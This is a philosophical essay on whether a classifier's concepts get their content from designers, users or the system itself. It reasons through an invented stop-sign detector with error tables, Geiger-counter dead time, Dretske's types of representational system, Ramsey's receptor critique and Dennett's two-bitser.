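# Whose Viewpoint Fixes the Concepts of a Classifier: the Designer's or the System's Own

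## The question, the terms and an example

A classifier is a computer system that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs that show a stop sign and photographs that do not. Many classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on examples that people have already sorted. Makers and users of a working classifier tend to say that it recognises stop signs, that it has the concept "stop sign", or that some part of it represents a stop sign. Several facts could make these statements true: the engineers wanted a system that finds stop signs, the photographs they trained it on contained stop signs, and some quantity inside the network rises when a stop sign is in view, although it may rise for other things as well. When these facts support different answers, anyone who reports what the classifier represents has to say which of them counts, and why.

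Philosophers have long argued about the corresponding question for minds, which is how a physical state of a brain can be about something else. Machine-learning researchers use much of the same vocabulary for other purposes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate the two usages. For an engineer, a representation is an encoding inside a model that helps the model do its job, and the engineer rarely needs to explain what gives the encoding its meaning. Most philosophers require a representation both to track some feature of the world and to play the right kind of role in the system. Landau and Keren accept the engineering usage, but they object when researchers start from it and draw conclusions that only the philosophical notion would support.

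### How a classifier is trained

The usual method is supervised learning. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe it for a system that has to tell houses, cars, people and pets apart. The engineers collect a large set of images and label each one with its category. They run an image through the machine, which produces a score for each category. The correct category should get the highest score, but before training it probably will not, so the engineers measure the error and use it to correct the machine.

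They correct a large set of numerical weights. Nayar (2025), in *Neural Networks*, starts from the simplest unit, the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it is not. His example decides whether to go to the movies. The inputs are good weather (weight 4), company (weight 2) and a theatre close by (weight 2), and the bias is −5. Good weather and company give 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, so the output is 1. Company and a close theatre in bad weather give 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the output is 0. The unit would run the same way if its first input stood for something other than weather, so the sum is a decision about the movies only because of how Nayar describes the inputs.

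A network for images contains a great many such units in layers. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the number that a unit produces is its activation. Nayar replaces the abrupt step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. That makes gradual correction possible. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compared the weights to adjustable knobs: pick a training sample, run it through, turn the knobs so that the error falls, and repeat until they settle. In symbols, each weight changes by the rule

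w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where E is the error on the current sample, η is a small step size, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. LeCun likens the process to walking down a mountain in fog by always taking the steepest way down. Afterwards the engineers test the machine on samples that played no part in training.

The labels enter this procedure only as target numbers. In LeCun's slides a car is +1 and a traffic light is −1, and the network never receives the words "car" and "traffic light". The engineers also do not specify which features of the image the network should use. Any feature that separates the two groups of training samples will reduce the error. If two features always occur together in the training photographs, both fit the labels equally well, although one may be easier for the network to compute.

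### Internal state, content, concept, misrepresentation

An internal state is a measurable condition inside a system, such as the activation of a hidden unit or group of units. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, use this neutral term in *Use and usability* because a person can measure an internal state without having decided whether it represents anything.

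Content is what a state is about, or what it presents as being the case. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives these examples: a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana; the blue stripe on a map that stands for the river there; and the needle of a gas gauge, which is about the fuel in the tank. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality". It has no special connection with intentions, which are one kind of state that is about something.

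Two expressions can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in content. Speaks borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, but calling a sheep a creature with a heart is not the same as calling it a creature with kidneys. Likewise, in a set of photographs where every stop sign is a red octagon and every red octagon is a stop sign, "stop sign" and "red octagon" pick out the same objects but differ in meaning.

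In the thin sense that suits classifiers, a concept is a reusable state that represents a category and that the system uses to sort things. Many philosophers require more of a concept, for instance that it can combine with others to form thoughts. A detector could have the concept "stop sign" in the thin sense without having anything like a thought.

A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports a common view that nothing is a genuine representation unless it can misrepresent. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. A state can have an unusual cause without being in error. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with people seeing faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a face-sensitive region of the brain responds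 to an outlet exactly as it does to a face. If the response stands for "face or face-like object", it is correct both times, and the outlet is just one of its causes. If it stands for "face", because the task is to find other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake, even though the brain recording is the same on both readings.

The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes what makes a state have any content at all from what makes it have its particular content. These two problems are easy to confuse, but a person can be confident that a detector's output means something without knowing whether it means "stop sign".

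### Derived and original intentionality

A thing has derived intentionality if its content comes from someone who made it, uses it or interprets it. Printed words are the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists pictures and signposts. On one well-developed account, set out by Speaks, a word's meaning in a community comes from what speakers mean by it, and what a speaker means depends on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience. A thing has original intentionality if no other intention or interpretation explains its content. Many philosophers think that only mental states have original intentionality. John Searle, who calls it "intrinsic", and Daniel Dennett are the best-known opponents in the long dispute over whether a machine could have it.

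Stop signs can be a confusing example because the sign itself has content. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accept that a stop sign means "stop" by social convention, but they deny that a mental state about a stop sign must also get its content by convention. The mental state may be about the sign because it satisfies some natural condition, such as one on its causes. They point out that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but this only explains how the images came to exist and does not make their content conventional. By the same reasoning, the fact that people built a detector does not by itself show that its states get their content from people.

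Adams and Aizawa doubt that brain states get their content by agreement, partly because nobody can single out a particular brain state and attach a meaning to it. This reason does not apply to classifiers, because engineers can single out any unit in a network, and they attach a meaning to one whenever they name an output.

Whether content is original and whether it is inside the system are separate questions. Content is original if it does not depend on an interpreter. It is strictly inside the system if the system's present physical condition is enough to fix it. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on what a state was selected or trained to do, holds that content is original but usually denies that it is inside the system. Its supporters want to explain original intentionality, and they tend to agree that two exact physical replicas can differ in what their states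 are about if they have different histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* uses "externalists" for those who hold that relations to the natural or social surroundings help to fix content, and "internalists" for those who hold that the individual's intrinsic properties are enough.

Two detectors could have identical weights but different training histories. Suppose engineers trained one on street photographs with stop signs, and the other in a town that has no stop signs but many red octagonal shop signs. On a historical theory, the two could differ in content, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference. It is harder to say whether that content would be original, because people chose the labels in both cases, and a function can ground original content only if it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Otherwise the explanation would be circular.

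### Clancey's question: who owns the representations?

In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, the AI researcher William Clancey (1989) put the question in a form that suits engineered systems: "Who owns the representations (robot, designer, or observer)?" By "robot" he means any computer program that serves as a model of a thinking agent. He suspected that many of his colleagues noticed patterns in a program's behaviour, described them in their own terms, and then mistook the descriptions for mechanisms inside the program. He found four answers in the robotics of his day, which differ in where they locate the robot's knowledge.

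In classical planning, the dominant approach at the time, programmers store knowledge in the robot's memory as a map of the world and rules for making plans. The robot consults these to act. On this view the representations belong to the robot, although they contain only what a designer expected to matter.

Stanley Rosenschein put the knowledge in the designer's specification, a formal description of how the machine's states should correspond to the states of its surroundings. He then compiled this specification into a circuit. The circuit stores no statements about the world. Descriptions of what the machine "knows" belong to the theory the designer used to derive the circuit.

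Philip Agre saw knowledge as the capacity to maintain certain relations with one's surroundings while acting. His program played a game in which kicked ice cubes destroy bees. It used terms that identified objects by their role in the current action, such as the ice cube that the one just kicked is about to hit, and had no general map of every ice cube. Such a term is indexical because what it refers to depends on who is acting and when, and functional because it identifies an object by its use, not its objective properties.

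The fourth answer, from the artist Harold Cohen and his drawing program AARON, is that the observer supplies the knowledge. Viewers of AARON's drawings see depth and figures standing in a garden, some in front of others. The program works by simple two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space on the page, and stores no picture of the finished drawing. Much of what a viewer would say AARON knows about solid objects is the viewer's own description of the drawing.

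Clancey thought that the newer approaches still depended on the designer. Rosenschein's specification is still a text, and its author can come to read it differently. Agre's terms are still names that Agre chose. Clancey also concluded that representations in programs are never objective, a much stronger claim that his four cases do not establish. His distinction between the standpoints is valid without that claim, but he gives no rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

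A trained classifier also differs from most of the programs he discussed, because its engineers supply labels and an architecture but do not write its features. The designer's categories come in through the labels, so the designer's description of what a stop-sign detector detects is "stop sign". An observer who compares the outputs with the photographs may prefer "red octagon". Fitting the behaviour better does not by itself make that phrase the system's own. The detector has pixel values to work with and, during training, an error to reduce, which may or may not be enough to single out either description.

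### A stop-sign detector with figures

The following example and its figures are invented. Engineers train a detector on labelled photographs in which every stop sign is a red octagon and no other object is. They run it on 1,000 new photographs. Of these, 400 show a stop sign, again always a red octagon, 100 show a red octagonal shop sign, and 500 show neither. The detector "fires" when its output is above the threshold the engineers set.

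| Photographs | Number | Detector fires | Errors if the content is "stop sign" | Errors if it is "red octagon" | Errors if it is "whatever makes it fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 400 | 392 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Red octagonal shop signs | 100 | 96 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 493 | 109 | 17 | 0 |
| Share correct | | | 89.1% | 98.3% | 100% |

If the content is "stop sign", the detector misses 8 stop signs and raises 96 + 5 = 101 false alarms, for a total of 109 errors. If the content is "red octagon", the detector should fire on the shop signs too. The 96 shop signs it fired on now count as correct and the 4 it didn't fire on count as misses, so the total is 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 errors. The weights, images and outputs are the same in both cases, and only the scoring of the 100 shop-sign photographs differs. The two contents would have given identical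 scores on the training photographs, so the training results would not help to choose between them.

Any detector gets a perfect score if its content is "whatever makes it fire", even one that fires on every second photograph regardless of what is in it. A state with that content could never misrepresent anything. We therefore can't find the content by looking for the description with the best score, because that search always ends with "whatever makes it fire". Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem.

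For some purposes the choice makes no difference. A car that brakes at 96 shop signs is a problem whatever the detector's state is about. But the choice does affect the diagnosis. If the state is about stop signs, the detector got 96 photographs wrong, whereas if it is about red octagons, the detector got them right and the fault lies with the people who mistook it for a stop sign detector.

### The decisions to take

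Anyone who has to state and defend what this detector represents must first decide whether its firing has content or is only evidence from which people draw conclusions, as they do from smoke. If it has content, something must fix that content. It could be what the designers and users intend, which favours "stop sign". It could be what caused the state and what training shaped it to do, though the perfect overlap in the training photographs then makes the answer unclear. Or it could be the information, uses and errors available to the detector itself.

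None of these can be applied with confidence until someone has tested which feature the detector responds to and uses. "Red octagon" is so far a guess from 1,000 photographs, and a certain shade of red next to a certain angle might produce the same counts. After that test, someone must decide whether the content is the detector's own or comes from the people around it, and then whose viewpoint should count for the purpose at hand.

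## Deciding whether a detector's output has content or is only evidence

Smoke is evidence of fire, but it is not about fire. If a stage machine produces the smoke and somebody calls the fire brigade, only the caller has made a mistake. The stop-sign detector's firing may likewise be only evidence. A Geiger counter is a closer comparison, because people built it to learn something from its clicks, although each click follows from physics alone.

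### What a click distinguishes

The sensitive part of the counter is a sealed tube of inert gas with a wire along its middle. A power supply keeps several hundred volts between the wire and the wall. When an ionising particle crosses the tube, it knocks electrons off some of the gas atoms. The voltage pulls these electrons towards the wire fast enough to knock electrons off other atoms, which do the same in turn. This avalanche produces a pulse of current, which a circuit turns into a click and adds to a count. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, uses the counter as an example of an instrument whose reliability depends on a physical process. If the voltage is high enough, a charge has to form when an ionising particle passes through.

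A Geiger counter's click distinguishes between very few possibilities. The avalanche grows to about the same size whatever started it, so the click is the same for beta particles and gamma rays, for high and low energies, and for different sources. Suppose a prospector hears 30 clicks a minute in an empty field and 60 a minute beside a certain rock. About half the clicks beside the rock come from background radiation, but the prospector can't tell from a single click whether the background or the rock caused it. Silence is ambiguous too, since most gamma rays pass through the tube without starting an avalanche, and a metal wall stops alpha particles before they reach the gas.

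The prospector can still conclude from the clicks that the rock is probably radioactive, without supposing that the clicks are about the rock or anything else.

### A count that is too low

After an avalanche, slow positive ions weaken the field around the wire, and until they drift away the tube cannot produce another full pulse. This interval is the dead time, τ. If the counter registers m counts a second, the tube is dead for a fraction mτ of each second, so all m counts came from the remaining 1 − mτ. The true rate n is therefore

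n = m / (1 − mτ)

With a dead time of 100 microseconds (0.0001 seconds) and a reading of 5,000 counts a second, the tube is dead for 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 of the time. The true rate is 5,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 10,000 a second. At a reading of 100 a second, the formula gives about 101, so the error hardly matters at low rates. The formula assumes that a particle arriving during the dead time does not prolong it.

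The reading of 5,000 is wrong only relative to the scale that the makers gave the instrument. The tube produced 5,000 pulses and the circuit counted every one, so the reading would be exact if the dial were labelled "pulses per second". If the label is "particles per second", the makers could correct the error without changing the tube, by printing 10,000 where the dial now has 5,000. The uncorrected reading has no fault as evidence, because anyone who knows the dead time can work out the true rate from it.

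The philosopher Fred Dretske shared the common view that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes a passage in which he credits only systems that can misrepresent with "something approximating meaning". By that standard, the number on the dial has content, but the avalanche in the tube does not.

### Dretske's three kinds of representational system

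In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Dretske (1984) defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. A tachometer qualifies because its function is to indicate engine speed, as does a doorbell, whose function is to indicate whether somebody is pressing the button. Smoke has no such function. Error is possible because a system can have the function of indicating something without actually indicating it. If a short circuit makes the doorbell ring, the ringing does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button, but the bell still has the function of indicating this, so it misrepresents.

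Dretske also sorted representational systems into three types by where their functions come from, as summarised in *The Nature of Consciousness*. Type I consists of conventional symbols, such as maps and codes, which have no power of their own to indicate anything. A witness who uses a salt cellar to stand for a lorry supplies both its meaning and its movements. Type II consists of natural signs that people have put to use, such as gauges. The fuel in a tank moves the fuel gauge's needle, but people give that movement its function.

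Type III consists of natural signs that have their own indicator functions. *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors* (Salay, 2011) retells Dretske's example of a bacterium that lives without oxygen. The bacterium contains tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north, which in its habitat leads down to water without oxygen. Dretske held that natural selection gave the magnets the function of indicating where such water lies. He thought learning could give an internal state a function in a similar way.

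The Geiger counter is a Type II system. The stop-sign detector is at least Type II, since photographs cause its output and people chose what to use that output for. The words "stop sign" on a screen are Type I, because the engineers could have made the same output print any words. This leaves open whether training can give the state that produces the words a function of its own.

The content of a Type II system can't always be read off its mechanism. Dretske says that a fuel gauge's construction and the laws that govern it clearly reveal what it indicates, but a gauge indicates several things at once. The position of the needle depends on the amount of fuel, the height of a float and the current in a wire. Inspection reveals all of these dependencies but not which one the gauge is meant to indicate, and on Dretske's definition that is the one it represents.

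A plainer case is a sealed metal capsule that expands as the air pressure around it falls. The capsule can drive a dial marked in hectopascals, as part of a barometer, or one marked in metres, as part of an altimeter. If a storm lowers the pressure by 10 hectopascals, the barometer is right, but an altimeter on the same shelf reads about 80 metres too high. Examining the capsules would not show which instrument was wrong, because they are identical. Similarly, an engineer might discover everything that the stop-sign detector responds to and still not know which of its responses were mistakes.

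### Ramsey's complaint

Neuroscientists often treat a brain cell that fires when an edge is in view as representing the edge. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks this practice rests on a weak idea, the receptor notion, which he attacks in his chapter *The receptor notion and its problems*. On this notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi reports one of Ramsey's examples in *Representation Re-construed*. The trigger of a gun regularly and reliably moves the firing pin, so the firing pin would represent the trigger. By the same reasoning, rust would represent water and oxygen.

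Dretske's requirement of a function should exclude such cases, but Ramsey argues that it is not enough to do so. Evolution connected the bacterium's magnets to its propellers because the magnets reliably line up in a useful direction. The propellers turn accordingly, but they do not use the magnets to find anything out. Ramsey calls the magnets a "causal mediator" between the water and the movement, rather than an informer. He holds that information is just what somebody could learn from a relation between two things, and that the relation can have its effects whether or not anybody learns from it. Salay illustrates this with a sample of salt that starts to dissolve when water falls on it. A chemist could work out from the salt when the water arrived, but the salt will dissolve whether or not she does.

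In one car, the stop-sign detector's output lights a lamp on the dashboard, and a driver who sees the lamp concludes that there is a stop sign ahead. She learns something, so for her the lamp is an informer. In another car, the same output goes straight to the brakes. By Ramsey's standard it is then a mediator, like the firing pin, although the two networks are identical.

Ramsey's standard does not rule out all representation, even though brains also consist of causes and effects. He accepts that some notions of representation have real explanatory value in classical theories, which explain thinking as computation over symbols. He objects only to counting states that do nothing but respond as representations. Akagi agrees in *Representation Re-construed* that it would be absurd for a firing pin to represent a trigger, but he doubts that Ramsey has described cognitive scientists fairly. They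 may be relying on more than the receptor notion when they say that a cell represents an edge, though this defense does not yet specify what else they rely on.

Ward (2026) proposes one candidate test for directive states, which steer what a system does. Such a state counts as a representation only if it can occur without any particular behaviour following. The firing pin fails a test of this kind because it has one effect, which the shape of the gun determines. Now suppose that the detector's output goes to a controller, which always adds a sign to a map but brakes only if the car is moving. No single movement follows from the output, and the controller's responses have little in common except that they all suit the presence of a sign. If Ward's test carries over from directive states to detectors, the output that feeds the controller passes and the output wired to the brakes fails. Passing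 would show that the output functions as a representation, but not whether it represents a stop sign or a red octagon.

Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that no neuron can be a detector. A magnetised rod pulls on nearby metal, but it is a metal detector only if somebody uses it as one. Salay seems right that being a detector is a role in a larger system, but her own comparison with ants weakens her inference that single neurons can never be detectors. An ant is a worker only within a colony, but the individual ant is still the worker. A unit could likewise be a detector because of its role in a network.

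### Evidence without content

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue for attributing content to AI systems through a dialogue between a philosopher and an imaginary engineer, Alfred, who thinks such attributions are just loose talk. Alfred compares his programs to hammers, which are useful for driving nails even though nobody asks what they mean. The philosopher replies that people use hammers to get something done, whereas a doctor uses a program that assesses moles to learn something, and that getting information out of a program requires treating it as having content.

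The last step of this reply is too quick. A forester learns a tree's age from its rings without supposing that the rings are about years. Cappelen and Dever later admit that they did not give Alfred his best position, which they call "No-Content-Just-Evidence". Their example is an imaginary network called StopSignDetector, which makes a red light blink. Once it is thoroughly trained, people should take the blinking as evidence that something is a stop sign, but not as having content that involves stop signs. It is reasonable to form beliefs based on reliable detectors, and on this view that is all people are doing when they rely on the light.

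The invented stop-sign detector fired at 98% of the stop signs, 96% of the red octagonal shop signs and 1% of the other photographs. If those rates stay the same, anyone can calculate how strongly its firing counts as evidence of a stop sign in different surroundings.

| Photographs | Stop signs | Shop signs | Neither | Firings | Firings with a stop sign in view | Firings with a red octagon in view |
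|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shop signs, as in training | 400 | 0 | 500 | 397 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| The original 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 493 | 79.5% | 99.0% |
| A street with many shop signs | 100 | 400 | 500 | 487 | 20.1% | 99.0% |

In the third row, for example, the detector fires at 98 stop signs, 384 shop signs and 5 other things, so 20.1% of its firings (98 / 487) are at stop signs. A driver on that street should not expect a stop sign when the lamp lights up. She can know this without any opinion on the lamp's content, just as the prospector can allow for background radiation without deciding what a click means.

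### Does reliability need content?

Cappelen and Dever object that the view assumes StopSignDetector reliably detects stop signs. They say the network really detects some structural property of photographs, S, which may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Training establishes only that most of the positive examples had S and most of the negative ones lacked it, which is no reason to expect S to go with stop signs in new photographs. They point to tiny changes to an image that people hardly notice but that alter a network's output. They also point out that two networks with the same training data can sort new cases differently, so they must be responding to different properties.

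Part of this objection is that nobody can call a detector reliable without saying what it is reliable about. That is true, but it is only a small problem for the evidence view, because the detector's user can choose what she wants to know. In the original 1,000 photographs, the firing is 79.5% reliable as a sign of a stop sign and 99.0% reliable as a sign of a red octagon. She can accept both figures. She would have to choose between them only if she wanted to settle what the firing means, a question the evidence view leaves out.

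The other part, about new photographs, is more serious. Engineers address it by testing the detector on photographs they kept out of training. Suppose these photographs are like those in the first row of the table, and the detector again makes 8 misses and 5 false alarms. It is then right about 887 of 900 photographs, or 98.6%, and its measured hit rate of 98% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the detector is reliable for photographs of the same kind. To obtain it, people have to understand the labels, but nobody has to attribute content to the network.

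The test record is no evidence about the street with many shop signs, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and had the same gap. Duede gives general reasons to expect such gaps. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. In many domains, unusual cases are also so varied, and so common in total, that a test set will capture only some of them. He concludes that a good test record is not enough to justify belief in a network's reliability, because nobody can examine the network's workings well enough to say when it will fail. Duran is more optimistic. He argues that rare but serious errors need not make people withdraw their trust in reliable algorithms, and he sets out further conditions meant to prevent those errors.

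Neither Duede's worry nor Duran's answer depends on content. The engineers don't know what S is or how often S and stop signs occur together where they will use the detector. They could learn both by experiment while still treating the network's output as only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire.

Cappelen and Dever also suggest that the causal link between S and the output "trumps" any link between stop signs and the output. The Geiger counter shows why this is doubtful. Ionisation in the tube's gas sets it off, and in that sense the counter detects neither uranium nor contaminated soil. An inspector can still rely on it to find contaminated soil, because she knows how the soil produces the ionisation and what else might. If S turns out to be something like "red octagon", the detector can be explained in a similar way. Road authorities make stop signs red and octagonal, so the sign causes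 the photograph to have S, and S causes the detector to fire. The engineers should worry if they don't know what S is, but the existence of S is harmless.

Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a good enough theory of reliability would come very close to a theory of content. The table gives this some support. As the surroundings change, the share of the detector's firings with a stop sign in view falls from 98.7% to 20.1%, but the share with a red octagon in view stays at about 99%. Someone looking for the condition that reliably accompanies the firing in all these surroundings would find "red octagon", which is also a serious candidate for the content of the detector's output.

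But she would not have found a standard of error. In each row, the detector fired five times with no red octagon in view. A student of reliability can call these firings misleading, or she can look for a more exact description of S that also covers them, which would only improve her figures. If she keeps refining the description, she ends up back at "whatever makes it fire". To stop earlier, she would have to say that the detector was supposed to fire at red octagons, or at stop signs, and she cannot learn that by measuring reliability. The two approaches are close, but they merge only if somebody assigns the detector a function.

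In a report about the invented detector, the counts are enough to support the statement "In photographs like these, 79.5% of firings came with a stop sign in view," which is only about evidence. The statement "The detector mistook 96 shop signs for stop signs" attributes content to the detector's output, so anyone who writes it has to be able to say where the standard of correctness comes from.

### Where the comparison with a Geiger counter breaks down

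A classifier is like a Geiger counter in that each responds identically to different causes, gives evidence whose strength varies with the surroundings, and can err by a standard that people supplied. They differ in how they came to respond as they do. The makers of a Geiger counter know what will set it off, because they choose the gas and the voltage to exploit a known process. The makers of a classifier choose examples and a measure of error, and optimisation finds the feature.

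An instrument can be trustworthy even if its users don't understand how it works. Duede points out that seventeenth-century astronomers did not understand how their lenses magnified, and that alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. They could trust these instruments because a stable physical process connected the reading to the world and they had found its limits by trial. He thinks that a deep network lacks such a process, since no direct causal connection between the world and the model produces its output. This claim is too strong for a detector attached to a camera, where light from the sign causes the pixel values, which in turn cause the output. But known physics gives us reason to trust only the camera. Training produced the function that turns pixels into the detector's output, and another training run might produce a different one.

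Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts instruments that learn with the classical assumption that an instrument's makers fix in advance how its readings depend on the world, justify this with a physical model and then calibrate the instrument against known standards. In an instrument that learns, the training data and the measure of error become part of the measuring procedure. Two such instruments may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, and calibrating one may show only how it performs on data like those its makers used. Žliobaitė concludes that in such instruments, uncertainty about training data and modelling choices affects what counts as a measurement outcome, as well as limiting what scientists can infer from it.

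Whether a detector's output has content depends largely on whether the standard for judging it is part of the detector or imposed from outside. Printing a new scale on a Geiger counter's dial doesn't change how the tube works. But if the makers of a stop-sign detector add photographs of shop signs labeled "not a stop sign" and retrain it, they change what the network responds to. People use the labels to score the detector, but the labels also help to build its mechanism, which makes it harder to dismiss the standard as something people merely attach to the device.

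A network also has many stages, whereas in the counter only the tube responds selectively, and the circuits behind it just pass the pulse along. Suppose one hidden unit in the detector is active when the image contains red, a second is active when it contains an eight-sided outline, and a later unit fires only when both are active. Suppose the detector then fires at a white octagon lit by the setting sun. A natural explanation is that the first unit wrongly registered the octagon as red, which led the later unit to fire.

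Something is evidence only for somebody who can draw a conclusion from it, and the later unit just multiplies and adds. A supporter of the evidence view can therefore treat the first unit's activity as evidence for an engineer who measures it, but only as a cause for the rest of the network. This is consistent, and Ramsey would probably approve, but the explanation no longer includes a mistake by the first unit. An engineer who wants to keep the mistake in her explanation has to hold that the unit's activity was about redness and explain what made it so.

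## Fixing the content by what designers and users intend

If a unit's activity is about redness, something must have made it so. People gave printed words and fuel gauges their meanings, and one view extends this to classifiers. On this view, a state of an artefact means what its makers or users intend it to mean, and departures from that intention are errors. The stop-sign detector's firing means "stop sign" because the engineers built it to fire at stop signs, so it is in error when it fires at a shop sign or does not fire at a stop sign.

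### Intended-use theories

Cummins (1989), in *Mental Representation and Meaning*, calls these "intended-use" theories. The best-developed versions build on the philosopher Paul Grice and, like the account of word meaning that Speaks sets out, start from what speakers intend. Convention then extends this to words and road signs. A sign R means M because its users share a plan on which anyone who uses R means M by it. In a broader version, the intended use need not be communication. This suits instruments better, since an engineer who wires a detector to a car's brakes isn't using it to communicate.

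Cummins argues that even if such theories work for words and road signs, they can't explain representations in the mind. When a person hears a sentence, her brain may produce a representation of its speech sounds, but she doesn't use it with any intention, or even consciously. Its user would have to be some part of her brain with beliefs and intentions of its own, and Cummins sees no reason to think that such a part exists. Even if it did, the theory would explain one kind of content by another that is just as mysterious. He briefly considers replacing intentions with something simpler, such as the goals and plans in AI programs, but he worries that a data structure, unlike an intention, probably can't be about water as opposed to a different substance that looks just like it.

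His objection applies to a classifier's hidden units, because the later units that take their activity as input don't intend anything by it. It doesn't apply to the classifier's output, which has users with ordinary intentions, such as drivers and road authorities.

### Dennett's two-bitser

The best-known example of the rule is a coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, calls it a "two-bitser", from the American slang for 25 cents. When a customer inserts a quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. It sometimes rejects a good quarter or accepts a slug, a worthless piece of metal. Dennett imagines slugs of a kind, K, that put the device into state Q as reliably as quarters do. If these slugs became common, the owners would probably pay for a more sensitive tester, but while the slugs are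 rare, a better device isn't worth the money.

The same laws of physics put the device into state Q whether it receives a quarter or a K-slug, so they don't make one acceptance correct and the other a mistake. According to Dennett, the device counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of slugs or of both, only because of "the shared intention of the device's designers, builders, owners, users". He expects even his opponents to agree about artefacts.

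Suppose somebody installs the same device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck these coins from the stock they used for US quarters, with the same weight, thickness and diameter but a different design. Dennett reports that standard vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. The device works in Panama without adjustment, even with "Model A Two-Bitser" stamped on it, but US quarters now count as slugs. If it accepts 90 quarter-balboas, 8 US quarters and 2 K-slugs, it has made 92 mistakes by the American standard and 10 by the Panamanian standard.

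Dennett then asks about the first quarter-balboa that the device accepts. After ten years of American service, it might have mistaken the coin for a US quarter out of habit, or it might already have recognised a quarter-balboa. He imagines a counter inside that stands at 1,435,792 and that nobody resets for the journey, and asks whether this would make a difference. His own answer depends on why the device is in Panama:

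- If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise there selected it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is already correct, even if nobody reset the counter.
- If somebody sent it to Panama by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing. The people in charge may soon notice that the device is useful and give it the job, and from then on its acceptances mean "quarter-balboa".
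- If it arrived by sheer coincidence, the same holds as for the mistake.

This follows Ruth Millikan's view that a thing's proper function comes from what it was selected for.

The verdict on the device that arrived by mistake is debatable. Its makers built it to accept US quarters and nobody has given it another job, so one could equally say that the first quarter-balboa fooled it. Dennett doesn't explain why the makers' intention has lapsed. Perhaps he thinks an intention counts only while people are using the device in accordance with it, and nobody in Panama is doing so yet. If so, makers have no permanent authority over what their products' states mean. New owners have limited authority too. Dennett mentions only new purposes that the device would reliably serve, so a bank could not make state Q mean "forged banknote" just by wanting it to.

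By the end of the essay, Dennett has taken back much of the rule. He thinks people are in the same position as the two-bitser, and he denies that anyone can settle what a thing is for by asking its maker. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Later users are no better authorities, since the franchise holder "may be a fool". Dennett recommends looking at what the thing does well. For the stop-sign detector, that test favours "red octagon" over "stop sign". It would favour "whatever makes it fire" even more, unless we consider only functions that serve some purpose. For a detector in use, that purpose would presumably be somebody's, so intentions would matter again.

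### One detector and two buyers

A road authority buys the invented detector to count stop signs. By its standard, the detector makes 109 errors in the 1,000 photographs, and the count of 493 is 93 higher than the true 400. A paint manufacturer buys an identical copy to find out how many red octagonal signs might need repainting. Although neither buyer has misunderstood anything, the same output contains only 17 errors by the manufacturer's standard, and the count is 7 short of the true 500.

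The two could even share one detector and receive every firing at the same moment. A firing at a shop sign would then be false for the authority and true for the manufacturer. The rule allows this, but it makes content always relative to somebody. A report of 109 detector errors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that they are errors by the road authority's standard.

Dennett's cases also apply to the buyers. If the manufacturer chose the detector because it fires at red octagons, the detector is correct the first time it fires at a shop sign while working for the manufacturer. If a courier delivered the authority's copy to the manufacturer by mistake and an employee plugged it in, Dennett would say that it means nothing until somebody there finds a use for it.

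### Designers and annotators

Unlike the two buyers, who know what they want, the people behind a real classifier may not agree even on what counts as a stop sign. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, showed awkward examples from Tesla's data. Some stop signs are not on posts, some do not require the driver to stop, and a sign on a school bus applies only some of the time.

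Suppose that 10 of the 400 stop signs in the example are on school buses and not in force, and that the detector fired at all 10. An engineer making a map wants every stop sign, so she counts these firings as correct. Her colleague working on the brakes wants only signs that require the car to stop now, so he counts them as 10 more false alarms, for a total of 119 errors. Both may have signed the same specification for a "stop-sign detector".

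Annotators, the people who label the photographs, may have something else in mind again. Training uses their labels, so the designers' aims affect the network only as far as the labels express them. If an annotator labels a shop sign "stop sign", a supporter of the rule has to say whether her label or the designers' aim fixes the content. The label alone can't fix it, because then no label could be wrong, and people do find wrong labels and correct them by comparing them with what the designers wanted.

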